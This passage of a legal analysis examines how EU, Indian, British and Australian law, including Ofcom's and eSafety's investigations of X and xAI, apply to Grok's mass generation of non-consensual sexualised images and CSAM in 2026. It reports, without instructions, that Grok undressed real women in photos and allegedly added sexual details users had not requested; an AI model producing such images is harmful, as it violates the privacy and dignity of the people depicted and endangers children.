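The Court of Justice further reduced the value of the exemption on 2 December 2025, a few weeks before the Grok surge. The case concerned an advertisement that an unknown person placed in 2018 on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photos and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. Under the ordinary rules for hosts, removing it that quickly would usually have been enough to avoid liability.

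The Court held that Russmedia was jointly responsible with the advertiser for the woman's personal data under the GDPR, and could not use the hosting exemption to escape that responsibility. Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms allowed it to copy, change and distribute them. Before publication, it should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data and checked whether the advertiser was the person shown. If the advertiser was someone else, it should have refused to publish without the explicit consent of the person shown or another legal ground. It also had to take measures against copying.

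The Court treated the advertisement as data about the woman's sex life even though it was false. That should make it harder for xAI to argue in the EU that a picture is harmless to privacy because it is invented. xAI makes that argument against Asato in London, where the ruling does not bind the court. But the advertisement was for sex, and a picture of a woman in a bikini may fall outside the stricter rules for sensitive data, though it is personal data if people can recognise her.

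*Russmedia* was about users' advertisements, and it interpreted an older EU hosting rule that Article 6 has since replaced in similar words. Lawyers disagree about whether a social network must make the same checks. Checking every post on X would be enormously burdensome, and X would probably remove or delay a lot of lawful material. The burden would be much smaller if the checks covered only Grok's pictures, since the software already has the photo and the instruction before it posts anything. If the ruling extends to social networks, X could also owe data protection duties for a copy that a user uploads, even where Article 6 protects it from other kinds of liability.

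### India's conditional protection

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects intermediaries from liability for other people's information, provided they follow the government's due-diligence rules. They lose this protection if they help commit an unlawful act or fail to remove material after an official notice. One form of the protection also requires that the service not select or modify the information it transmits. Grok modifies photos by design, so X would find it hard to claim that form of protection for an edited picture.

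On 2 January 2026 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology ordered X to review Grok's technical and management safeguards, remove unlawful content and report back within 72 hours. The ministry warned that X could otherwise lose its protection under Section 79. It later gave X more time and found X's first answer inadequate. By 11 January, according to Indian officials, X had admitted shortcomings, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts.

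The threat worked quickly, at least compared with the European investigations, though X was under pressure from several governments that week. It did not establish that Grok's pictures were X's own content. A ministry can say that a company has broken the conditions for the defence, but a court would decide whether the defence applies in a particular case. Even if X lost the defence, a prosecutor or victim would still have to prove an offence or a civil wrong.

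India then changed its rules, making the authorship question less important. Since 20 February 2026, an intermediary that offers tools for making synthetic media has had to use reasonable technical measures to stop users from creating CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. The rules treat these measures as part of the due diligence on which immunity depends. A platform with an embedded generator can still be an intermediary for its users' posts, but it risks losing immunity if it neglects the generator. This is a practical compromise, although it gives the government considerable power over platforms, because the threat of losing immunity can also be used to press them to remove lawful speech.

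### Which acts immunity may still protect

One picture on X can involve several separate acts, and immunity may cover only some of them. The table gives the likely position for each act. The EU law entries exclude data protection claims, which fall outside the hosting exemption under *Russmedia*.

| Act | Section 230 in the US | Article 6 in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| X stores the woman's original photo | Protected | Protected |
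| X hosts a copy of Grok's picture that a user uploads | Probably protected | Protected until X knows it is illegal and fails to act |
| X's recommender spreads that copy | Courts disagree | Probably protected if X's role stays neutral |
| Grok makes the picture | Probably not protected; no ruling | Probably not protected; no ruling from the Court of Justice |
| The Grok account posts the picture | Probably not protected for xAI; unclear for X | Probably not protected for xAI; unclear for X |

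American courts disagree about whether an algorithm's recommendations are the platform's own conduct. In 2024 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a case against TikTok proceed partly on the basis that they are, while a New York appeals court took the opposite view in 2025, as Quinn Emanuel explains. Neither case involved an image made by the platform's own corporate group.

A user's repost is harder to classify than an uploaded copy, because on X it displays the original post from the Grok account. If X or xAI is responsible for the original, a repost may only show the company's own content to more people. Once someone saves the picture and uploads it again, the case for treating X as a host is much stronger. Even with immunity, X would still have to meet the Take It Down Act's removal deadline. British law makes this distinction differently, through its own definition of user-generated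 content, which affected what Ofcom could investigate.

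## Ofcom's investigation of X and the limits of the Online Safety Act

Ofcom enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, whose main duties concern content that users share with one another. Its power to act on an image can therefore depend on whose content the image is. Ofcom has been investigating X since 12 January 2026 but had not reached even a provisional finding by early December. It could not investigate illegal images made in Grok's standalone app.

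### What the Act requires of X

The Act covers three kinds of service: search services, services that publish pornography, and user-to-user services, where people can see what other users post. X is a user-to-user service. Its duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025 and the age-check rules since July 2025, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026). Both were therefore in force when the Grok episode began.

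X must assess the risk that people in Britain will come across illegal content on its service, and it must update that assessment before making any significant change. It must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and CSAM. Its systems must also limit how long such content stays up and remove it swiftly once X knows about it, and X must give users an easy way to report it. Separate duties require X to assess the risks to children who use its service and to use "highly effective" age checks to keep them away from pornography.

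The duty to update the assessment may matter most here. The photo-editing tool that X launched on 29 December 2025 looks like a significant change. If X did not assess the tool beforehand, it probably broke the Act on launch day, regardless of how people used the tool.

Outsiders cannot check X's British risk assessment. X has to publish a version of its EU risk reports, which is how Vergnolle could establish that none of them assessed Grok. In Britain, a platform has to send its assessment to Ofcom only if Ofcom asks for it. When a member of the public asked whether X had submitted one, Ofcom declined to answer because the law bars it from disclosing what it learns about a business as a regulator (Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026)).

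The Act regulates platforms' systems rather than individual posts. Ofcom does not tell platforms which pictures to take down, and Woodhouse notes that the regulator cannot resolve individual complaints. If the woman in the holiday photo complained, Ofcom could use her complaint only as evidence of how X runs its service.

The duties on illegal content also depend on what the criminal law forbids. English law treats breasts, buttocks and genitals as exposed if they are visible through transparent clothing or covered only by underwear, so an image showing a woman in a "transparent bikini" would probably count as an intimate image. An image showing her in an ordinary bikini is less certain to count, so part of Grok's output may fall outside these duties.

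### From an information request to a fine

An Ofcom investigation has four stages:

1. Ofcom gathers evidence, partly through legally binding information requests. A company that answers late, incompletely or inaccurately can be fined for that alone.
2. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke the Act, it issues a provisional notice of contravention, which sets out its views and the evidence for them.
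3. The company responds to the provisional findings.
4. Ofcom makes a final decision. It can order the company to comply or to remedy harm, and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

For X, the 10% limit applies. City AM's *After Grok, should the UK opt for an Australia-style social media ban?* put it at around £215 million in January, before SpaceX bought the group. In the most serious continuing cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to have a service blocked.

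### The case so far

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users in Britain. X met the deadline. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January after an "expedited assessment" of the available evidence (Ofcom, 2026). Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, welcomed the investigation but said that the public and the victims "will not accept any delay" (Roch Valley Radio, *Ofcom investigating X*).

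X announced its main restrictions on Grok two days later. Ofcom called them "a welcome development" on 15 January but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong. It sent X the first binding information requests within about a week of opening the case.

On 3 February Ofcom published a longer update, *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026). Ofcom said it was still gathering evidence, that such investigations typically take months, and that it was not investigating xAI. Two weeks later, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it announced a "behavioural audit" in which its researchers would test X and Grok on X during February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. The audit could show how well X's restrictions were working by then, but it could not recreate the service as it had been in the first week of January.

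Ofcom made its next substantive statement on Grok on 14 October, in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). In May it had accepted voluntary commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist content, and it confirmed then that these were separate from the Grok case (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). Much of the October press coverage was about those commitments.

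Ofcom's update on the Grok case is on its page *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), named after the Irish company that provides X in Britain. Ofcom found that some accounts could open age-restricted pornography on X without proof that their users were adults. This happened only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the Grok reports that prompted the case. X fixed the problem immediately when Ofcom raised it.

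Ofcom then narrowed the investigation. It stopped examining whether X had met its duties to assess risks to children and protect them from harmful content, along with the related complaints duties. It made no finding on any of these and may return to them if new information appears. It is still investigating X's compliance with its duties on illegal content, including the handling of reports and complaints about it.

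Ofcom narrowed its investigation by setting aside the duties that protect children as viewers, for example from seeing pornography. X's handling of CSAM made with Grok is still part of the case because sexual images of children are illegal content.

In October Ofcom was still in the first of the four stages, collecting evidence and considering whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the Act. It promised a further update "later this year" but had not published one by 2 December.

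### Why Ofcom investigated X and not the Grok app

Suppose again that the stranger makes the woman's picture in Grok's own app and keeps it. The Act's main duties cover an AI-made image only if users can share it with other users of the service or if it is search content, meaning something a person encounters in or through search results. A picture that a chatbot generates in a one-to-one conversation, without searching the web, meets neither condition. If the stranger then posts the picture on X, X has duties about it.

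The Act can therefore apply to only part of a chatbot. If a chatbot searches the web, its provider may have duties about the search results but none about the images the chatbot generates. Ofcom concluded in February that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service".

The exception is pornography. A service that publishes pornographic material, including material its own AI generates, must use highly effective age checks. Ofcom said in February that it was considering whether to investigate xAI under this rule, but it does not appear to have opened a case since. It had already used the rule against other AI services. It had fined an AI nudification site for lacking robust age checks, and Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* describes the investigation it began in January into Novi, the company behind the chatbot service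 Joi.com.

That fine shows that the pornography rule is poorly suited to this kind of harm. Ofcom fined the site for letting children in, even though its whole purpose was to undress people in photographs. If an adult passes an age check and then makes an intimate image of a colleague, the site has not breached the rule.

Cody Rei-Anderson, a lecturer in law and technology at Edinburgh Napier University, thinks ministers understate the problem when they call it a loophole. Rei-Anderson (2026) argues in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that Parliament built the whole Act around limiting the spread of harmful content. Platforms must consider, for instance, how easily, quickly and widely their service may spread it. That requirement suits a social network but has little bearing on a tool that gives one picture to one person.

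The criminal law narrowed the case further. In January 2026, sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, but the offence of creating or requesting one was not yet in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, noted that month that the creation offence was also not a priority offence under the Act. It concluded that Ofcom's investigation would not address the use of Grok to create the images, even on X, although Ofcom can examine how X let them spread.

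### Whether the Grok account's posts count as users' content

Even on X, the duties on illegal content apply only to user-generated content. Section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) defines this as content that a user generates, uploads or shares on the service and that other users may encounter. A picture that someone edits with X's tool and then posts plainly qualifies. A saved copy that someone uploads again also qualifies, and a repost probably does too, because a user has shared it.

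It is less clear whether the definition covers the Grok account's own public replies. This matters because those replies contained the millions of images that outside analysts counted.

Under section 55 of the Online Safety Act, a bot counts as a user if it interacts with users' content and is not "controlled by or on behalf of the provider of the service". X and Grok belong to the same group, and X offers Grok as a feature, so the Grok account probably doesn't count as a user. But the section also treats content as a user's if it was generated or shared "by means of software or an automated tool applied by the user". On that wording, when a stranger prompts Grok to make an image, the image counts as the stranger's content.

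Lawyers disagree on this question. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* states flatly that the output of accounts controlled by the provider is not user-generated content, whether a chatbot or a person runs them. The firm accepts that a platform's risk assessment may have to cover the tool, but doubts that this would have much effect, because the Act defines the relevant risks in terms of users' content.

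Simmons & Simmons considered Grok "clearly in scope" because it sits inside a social network where other people can see its output. That is a good argument that X is a regulated service, which nobody disputes, but it does not settle whose content a particular reply is. The firm also relied on Ofcom's guidance that AI-made content counts as user-generated when users share it, which Ofcom repeats in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). But with a public reply, it is unclear whether the user or the Grok account did the sharing.

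The tool reading seems better. Someone who tags Grok under a photo and tells it what to draw is applying an automated tool in the ordinary sense of the words, and the section does not also require the user to control the tool. Taylor Wessing makes the same point about chatbots that users hire from outside suppliers. It would also be strange if X owed people in Britain less protection from pictures its own chatbot published than from pictures strangers uploaded, as the other reading implies.

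For an exemption covering comments and reviews, section 55 defines "provider content" to include content published through an automated tool that the provider makes available on the service, which fairly describes Grok. Content that would also count as user-generated is treated as user-generated. Parliament evidently foresaw that a user's content might come from a provider's tool, but this rule formally applies only to that exemption, so it cannot settle whether Grok's output is user-generated.

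The main objection to treating Grok as the user's tool is that Parliament wrote an express rule about bots and excluded the provider's own bots from it. If every prompted reply belonged to the person who prompted it, that exclusion would be narrower, though it would still cover bots that post unprompted. The argument is also weaker where Grok added sexual details that nobody had requested, as Jess Asato alleges, since it is hard to say that the user generated those.

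In Britain, X would be better off if an image made by Grok counted as the company's own content. Its interests are the opposite in the United States, where immunity depends on the image being somebody else's content. The British position would be awkward for X to argue after its January warning to users, which treated prompting Grok the same as uploading.

X could not easily rely on xAI's separate legal identity either. If xAI controlled the Grok account independently of X, the account would itself count as a user under the rule for bots. To escape the duties, X would have to show that it controlled the account or that xAI ran the account on X's behalf. It would also have to show that the people giving the account instructions were not applying it.

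Content is illegal under the Act only if a platform can reasonably infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, such as an intention to share the image. Taylor Wessing notes that the Act does not explain whose state of mind counts when a bot produces the content. For Grok's replies, the natural candidate is the person who wrote the prompt, usually in public and under somebody else's photo, and that person's intention is often easy to infer.

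Ofcom has not published its reasoning. When it opened the case, it described the Grok account as "being used to create and share" the images, which fits the reading of Grok as a tool. It would probably have to defend that reading if it issued a provisional notice based on the account's replies. A notice based on the risk assessment would be easier to defend, because an edit tool raises the risk that users will post illegal pictures themselves.

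### Bringing chatbots into scope

The government moved to change the law soon after Ofcom explained what it could not do. On 16 February, thirteen days after Ofcom's update, it announced that it would bring AI chatbot providers within the Act's illegal content duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). (Ministers had been considering the regulation of chatbots since at least December 2025, so Grok sped the change up but did not start it.)

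The government took a power to make the new duties later instead of writing them into the bill then before Parliament. Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, objected in the House of Lords on 18 March that this "very broad power is not matched by substance". The amendment did not define a chatbot and covered only illegal content, which left out other harms to children (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

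The minister Sarah Jones described the power more confidently in the House of Commons on 14 April, saying that general-purpose chatbots "such as Grok" would have to remove non-consensual intimate images proactively or face enforcement by Ofcom (Parallel Parliament transcript). The same day, MPs rejected a proposal to make the developers of harmful chatbots criminally liable (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*).

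The bill became the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that ministers can now amend the Online Safety Act to deal with "illegal AI-generated content" and "AI services", meaning internet services capable of producing such content. Chatbots that were outside the Act in January remain outside it until ministers use this power.

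The government has begun slowly, opening a consultation on 8 December 2026 on which services to cover and what to require of them. It covers image, video and audio generators and AI tools that act on a user's behalf. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations are to follow later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Kidron's complaint about substance has held up fairly well, since the government was still asking what the duties should be seven months after it obtained the power to impose them.

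Rei-Anderson had warned against simply extending the existing duties to chatbots. A site that hosts thousands of AI models for download might have to examine what each one could produce, and a chatbot provider might feel obliged to monitor private conversations. The government's plan addresses part of this criticism. Providers would have to assess the risk that their service *produces* illegal content, not just the risk that it spreads such content. The plan does not yet address the privacy concern. Automated checks of prompts and finished images are less intrusive than having staff read conversations, but they are still monitoring, and the regulations will have to specify how much is required.

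### What changed while the case was open

X restricted Grok twice in January, first around the day of Ofcom's deadline and again two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. The timing suggests that Ofcom had some influence, but it was one of many authorities pressing X. India had set a deadline before Ofcom did, and Simmons & Simmons notes that Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. Nobody outside X can say which authority influenced it most. Reuters' tests in February showed that the restrictions were incomplete.

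The repair to X's age checks is the clearest result Ofcom can claim. Ofcom used its own powers to find the fault and told X, which corrected it. The repair is an improvement for children who use X, but it has little to do with the women and children whose photos Grok altered.

Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, went somewhat further. When MPs asked him on 20 October about the challenges facing the regulator, he gave X as an early example of a company that "has changed", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). The commitments on hate and terrorist content, which Ofcom negotiated with X within months, offer some support for this. X promised in May to meet targets for reviewing reported posts and to send Ofcom data every quarter for a year. The first report showed faster reviews, but Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively X was taking down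 illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

Ofcom's most useful contribution may have been to say publicly that under the Act it could not act against the standalone service, which gave ministers a specific gap to close. It has also been writing rules for all platforms, and in September it told them they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images (Ofcom (2026)).

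But Ofcom has made no finding on what X did wrong. It has reasons for taking its time. A company facing a fine of perhaps £200 million is entitled to see the evidence and answer it, and a decision that a court later overturns would help nobody. Cheshire told the committee that Ofcom's head of legal was one of two people in court that week against 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. The European Commission has been no faster with its own Grok case.

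But some of the delay looks avoidable. Documents would largely settle whether X updated its risk assessment before 29 December, and Ofcom could demand them in January. It could have reached a provisional view on that question first and left the harder ones about section 55 and content moderation for later. Instead it began with seven sections of the Act, and nine months passed before it dropped the duties on children to move faster. It may have had good reasons that it cannot disclose, since the law limits what it can publish about an ongoing case.

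Cheshire also told MPs that Ofcom had not known what Grok was doing with nudification until Ofcom investigated, saying "it just appeared". But Grok was already undressing women in images on X in May 2025, as NPR reported. The Act relies on platforms to look for such risks themselves, and a regulator that sees their assessments only on request will tend to learn about failures from the news.

Because of the delay, victims have no official account of how the images came to be made and shown. Such an account could have helped those who are suing. Other platforms that plan to let a chatbot post pictures in their feeds also have no ruling to guide them on whether those pictures count as user content under British law.

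## eSafety's action in Australia and the dispute over which rules bind X

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), had been investigating X over CSAM since October 2025, before the surge of Grok images began. Unlike Ofcom, it could also investigate image generation in Grok's standalone app. But its binding rules on how services operate covered the making and spread of sexual images of children, not of adults. X was also arguing in court that eSafety had applied the wrong rules to it, and won that case in August 2026. Parliament has since passed a law that will replace the disputed rules, but not until late 2027.

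### What eSafety can order a company to do

Under the Online Safety Act 2021, eSafety can issue a removal notice for a single image. It rarely needs to do so for intimate images, because most sites comply with an informal request. *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026), a set of eSafety staff briefs for a Senate hearing, gives figures for roughly the second half of 2025. eSafety received 3,843 reports of intimate image abuse and sent 567 informal requests, three-quarters of which led to removal. More than half of the reports concerned threats to share an image, so there was nothing to take down. Only 55 reports involved digitally altered images, up from 25 a year earlier.

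eSafety can also send a transparency notice, which makes a company report on how far it meets the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations. No court can enforce the expectations themselves, but a company that does not answer the notice as fully as it can risks a penalty.

The strongest rules are industry codes and industry standards, both of which are binding. Industry bodies draft a code for their part of the industry, and eSafety registers it if it contains adequate safeguards. If the industry doesn't produce an adequate code, eSafety can write a standard instead. A company that breaks a code faces a penalty only if it then ignores a direction to comply, whereas breaking a standard can bring a penalty straight away. The maximum penalty in either case is A$49.5 million (about US$33 million).

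eSafety cannot ban a service. It can ask the Federal Court to order a service out of Australia, but only if the provider has broken a penalty provision twice and the service poses a significant risk to the community.

### The letter to X and the exchange with Ofcom

eSafety (2026) later released some of its January correspondence under freedom of information law. On 8 January it wrote to X that the availability of "child sexual exploitation material", the Australian term for CSAM, "continues to appear particularly systemic on X". It had not found such material as easy to get on any other mainstream service.

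Those words described CSAM on X in general, not Grok's output. People were advertising the material with hashtags, some of them innocuous, so users could come across it by accident. eSafety had written to X five times between August 2024 and May 2025. In October 2025, X had acted against bot accounts, which reduced the use of some hashtags, but eSafety considered this inadequate. X removed specific items when eSafety reported them, but eSafety complained that X did too little on its own to find the material and stop it from spreading. The investigation it had opened in October was about this failure.

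That same week, an Ofcom official emailed Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner and a former public policy director at Twitter. Ofcom was due to decide its next steps the following Monday, 12 January. The official asked whether eSafety had seen CSAM or intimate images on X that Grok might have made, how xAI tried to prevent them, and whether X removed them quickly once someone reported them. Inman Grant replied within hours and suggested that the two regulators "compare notes". Her staff then told Ofcom about the October investigation and eSafety's court cases against X. Ofcom opened its own investigation that Monday.

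The exchange suggests that Ofcom was still gathering basic facts a few days before it opened its case. eSafety had a longer record of CSAM problems on X but had received few complaints about Grok. In its public statement of 9 January, it said reports had risen "from almost none to several" over the previous couple of weeks.

That number is a poor measure of how many Australians were affected, because people can complain only if they know that an image exists and that eSafety handles such cases. But the number still mattered, because removal notices for intimate images usually begin with a complaint. One member of the public wrote to eSafety on 11 January asking it to consider how much abusive material was being generated, not just how many complaints there were.

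### Two investigations without a published result

eSafety opened another investigation in mid-January, this time into xAI. Some press reports described both investigations as being about X and Grok together, but the Senate briefs distinguish them. The October investigation concerns X Corp. and the CSAM on its platform, and the January one concerns X.AI LLC and whether Grok could be used to make CSAM.

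Part of the evidence for the January investigation came from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child safety organisation. According to The Sizzle's *eSafety demands Elon Musk's X explain anti-CSAM safeguards amid AI deepfake scandal*, the foundation had found people on the dark web who claimed to have made sexualised images of girls as young as 11 with Grok. Rintoul's *Australia’s internet regulator launches second probe into X* quotes an interview in which Inman Grant explained the legal basis, saying that high-impact AI services had "affirmative duties to detect, deter, disrupt and prevent the generation of CSAM". Supporters of developer responsibility want a duty to prevent generation, and Australia had one in force more than a year before the episode.

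It did not cover adults, though. In the January briefs, eSafety told its officials that the codes and standards on unlawful material "cannot be used to address systemic issues" involving intimate images of adults. The codes on age-restricted material, which were due to start in March, would only keep children from seeing explicit images. eSafety could seek the removal of individual intimate images of adults that Grok produced, but it could not use the codes or standards to make xAI stop producing them.

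Britain had almost the opposite gap, since Ofcom could examine how X handled intimate images of adults but could not investigate the standalone app. Most of the people in Grok's sexualised images were adults, so the Australian gap was probably more serious in this episode.

eSafety does not appear to have announced a result in either investigation by early December 2026. The October investigation has an additional problem, because eSafety opened it under a standard that, according to the Federal Court, does not apply to X.

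### The transparency notice of 2023

X's dispute with eSafety over one questionnaire had already shown how long enforcement could take. On 22 February 2023, eSafety sent Twitter, Inc. a transparency notice with 31 questions about its handling of CSAM, due by 29 March. Twitter merged into X Corp. on 15 March. X Corp. replied on the due date but left five questions or sub-questions unanswered and answered others only in part, although it could have answered them more fully. It supplied the missing information on 5 May, after eSafety pointed out the gaps.

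eSafety then issued an infringement notice for A$610,500, according to Startup Daily's *eSafety takes on Elon Musk again* (2026). X argued that it didn't have to answer a notice addressed to Twitter, Inc., a company that no longer existed. It lost in the Federal Court in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025, as eSafety's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* reported.

The case ended by agreement on 21 May 2026. X admitted the breach, and the Federal Court of Australia ordered it to pay a A$650,000 penalty and A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs (*eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, 2026). Justice Wheelahan thought that a penalty near the maximum was appropriate for a large company, so that it was "not simply a cost of doing business".

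However, the maximum penalty was only A$687,500. X fought for three years and paid A$139,500 more than the original infringement notice, plus its own lawyers' fees. That is a small amount for a company of its size, so it has little reason to settle early. eSafety did gain a precedent that a company cannot escape a notice by merging into another one.

X also challenged a March 2024 notice about terrorist material, arguing in part that the Commissioner had no power to ask specific questions. According to eSafety's list of its legal proceedings, a tribunal decided that she had that power as long as the questions related to the government's expectations.

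### Whether X is also a messaging service

X's most important victory over eSafety came in a case about categories. The Online Safety Act sorts online services into several kinds, three of which matter here:

- A *social media service* has the sole or primary purpose of enabling social interaction between users.
- A *relevant electronic service* lets users contact each other by email, instant message or chat, or play online games together.
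- A *designated internet service* is a catch-all for other services that deliver material over the internet. The definition expressly excludes the other two kinds.

In June 2023 eSafety registered a code for social media services that X had helped create. eSafety rejected the industry's draft code for relevant electronic services and wrote a standard for them instead (the "messaging standard" below). A draft of the standard exempted any service whose main function fitted another code better. The final version dropped that exemption and applied "to the exclusion of any industry code". In an internal email, eSafety staff wrote that they wanted to stop companies "forum shopping", or picking the rules they preferred.

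X lets its users message each other, so eSafety concluded that X was a relevant electronic service as well as a social media service. On that view, the messaging standard replaced the social media code for X. X sued in May 2025. The company had good reason to prefer the code, because it had helped write the code and because, under the code, eSafety would have to issue a direction before seeking a penalty. Companies also regarded the standard as more burdensome in some respects, according to Information Age's *X wins lawsuit against Australia's eSafety Commissioner*.

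eSafety's argument was simple. Nothing in the Act says that a service can belong to only one category. Services increasingly combine functions, and Parliament wanted a law that could cope with new technology. If a social network runs a chat service, it should follow the rules for chat services.

Justice Elizabeth Raper of the Federal Court of Australia rejected this on 12 August 2026 in *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2026). She began with the definitions, reasoning that the "sole or primary purpose" test exists to decide which category a service belongs to when it has features of more than one. Parliament knew that social networks had messaging functions, because the official explanation of the bill mentioned those on Facebook and Instagram. If a messaging function were enough to put a service in the other category, most social networks would be in both, and the separate definition would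 have little purpose.

She then turned to the rest of the Act, which repeatedly treats the categories as alternatives. For example, the government can set different safety expectations for each kind of service, and eSafety conceded that a service in two categories could in theory face contradictory ones. Under the Act, a standard prevails over a code if the two conflict. The Act has no rule for conflicts between two codes or two standards, which suggested to her that Parliament did not expect a service to face such conflicts.

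Her last main point was that the Act gives priority to codes drafted by industry and allows eSafety to impose a standard only in limited circumstances. If eSafety could write a standard for one part of the industry and apply it to companies in another, it could bypass a code it had already approved. She also rejected eSafety's concern that companies would choose their own category, because the category depends on what the service is, and a court can decide that objectively.

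The court declared that the messaging standard does not apply to X Corp. in providing X. The standard still binds messaging services, because the court did not rule it invalid.

The judge's reading is reasonable, but the definitions also offer some support for eSafety. Parliament expressly excluded social media services from the catch-all category but not from the messaging category, so one could infer that it allowed an overlap there. Justice Raper considered that argument and found that the "sole or primary purpose" test outweighed it. An appeal court might have disagreed, but there is no public sign that eSafety has appealed. The regulator said in August that it would consider its next steps and that X still had to comply with the social media code.

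The ruling left eSafety another way to impose stricter rules on social networks. It could tell the industry that the social media code was deficient, allow time to fix it, and then write a standard for social media services if the industry failed to do so. This would take longer than applying an existing standard.

### Which rules now apply to Grok

The judgment's reasoning affects how Australian rules apply to an embedded generator, although the case did not concern Grok. The standalone Grok app is easier to classify. Its main purpose is not to connect users, so it is probably a designated internet service. eSafety is investigating xAI on that basis under the standard for those services (the "internet services standard"), which contains the duty to prevent an AI service from generating CSAM.

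Grok inside X is harder to classify. The court treated private messaging as a function of X that did not change X's category, and X could argue the same about its image tool. If the tool is part of X, it cannot be a designated internet service, because the Act excludes social media services from that category. The social media code would then apply instead of the generator-specific duty in the internet services standard.

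eSafety could reply that Grok is a separate service, which xAI happens to deliver through X. X Corp. and X.AI LLC are different companies, and eSafety treated them as providers of different services in January. The general terms of the industry codes help this argument somewhat, since they tell a company to identify the right rules for each online activity it undertakes. But the August ruling gives no test for deciding where one service ends and another begins.

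X's argument seems stronger for the X feed's picture-editing button, which has no use outside X, than for the Grok tab, where a user can have much the same private conversation as in the standalone app. The table shows the likely position under the CSAM rules.

| Service | Likely category | Binding rules | How eSafety can seek a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Social media service | Social media code | After X ignores a direction |
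| Grok inside X, as a feature of X | Part of a social media service | Social media code | After X ignores a direction |
| Grok inside X, as a separate xAI service | Designated internet service | Internet services standard | Directly |
| Grok's own app and website | Designated internet service | Internet services standard | Directly |

So the duty to prevent generation may apply only to the standalone product, even though the embedded one can publish an image to a victim's followers. The practical gap is smaller because X must still have systems to detect, remove and deter CSAM, which eSafety says applies whether or not AI made the material. xAI could also use the same safeguards everywhere, though it has not always done so.

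### Nudification services that left Australia

eSafety got faster results from companies whose only business was undressing people. On 2 September 2025 it issued a formal warning to the provider of two nudification websites, which together had about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The sites had no adequate safeguards against CSAM, in breach of the internet services standard. They could produce "young" as well as adult images, and they advertised that they could undress "any girl". The provider then suspended services in Australia.

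eSafety acted against another provider in May 2026, under the codes on age-restricted material that had started that March. eSafety's *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026), dated 19 May, classes the site as a "high impact generative AI" service and directs its provider to comply. The provider had failed to check users' ages before letting them generate or view pornography. In announcing the action, eSafety (2026) said that the provider was based in Argentina, that its site had nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month and that it had not responded to earlier contact. It had 14 days to comply. Otherwise eSafety could seek a penalty of up to A$49.5 million and tell search engines to stop listing the site.

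Like Ofcom's fine against a similar site, this direction covered only children's access to the tool, so the provider could comply by checking ages. The services that left Australia in 2025 have returned on similar terms. eSafety says three services had withdrawn by the end of that year (its January brief mentions only the two websites) and have since relaunched under a new owner with age checks and other safety measures.

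### Why small providers gave way sooner

A small foreign website has little to gain from a legal fight in Australia. If Australians make up a small part of its traffic, it can geo-block the country and lose almost nothing. eSafety says Chub AI, a small AI chatbot company, did this after receiving a transparency notice in October 2025. X, however, has many Australian users and the money to defend its position in court, where a win over eSafety can free it from a rule for years.

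Providers of single-purpose sites also had fewer legal arguments. A website that digitally undresses people is plainly a designated internet service, so its provider could not dispute the category as X did. The provider also could not easily point to valuable uses of its product. Inman Grant said of such services that she would "struggle to see a positive use case".

Apple and Google can add to the pressure on a small company. In August 2025 eSafety formally warned the Portuguese company behind OmeTV, an app that connects strangers by video, for not doing enough to stop adults from contacting children. eSafety then reminded Apple and Google that the app store code required them to act on the finding, and both removed the app. OmeTV's owner later withdrew the whole service from Australia. eSafety has not announced a finding against X or xAI, so it has had none to present to the app stores.

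X's willingness to litigate probably mattered at least as much as its size. It has contested transparency notices, the messaging standard, and a 2024 order to remove a video worldwide, which eSafety eventually dropped. Other large platforms agreed to changes after eSafety approached them. Roblox, a gaming platform, promised to stop adults from using chat to contact users under 16. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, changed its terms to require users to reduce the risk that models would be used to make CSAM. The Argentine provider ignored eSafety even though it was small.

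X did give way in part. It restricted Grok within about a week of eSafety's letter, although many other governments were pressing it too. X's January restrictions covered much of the world, whereas the nudification sites withdrew from one market and came back. But X has not accepted eSafety's view of its legal duties, and eSafety has not yet obtained a ruling that X or xAI broke any rule over Grok.

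### The Digital Duty of Care Act

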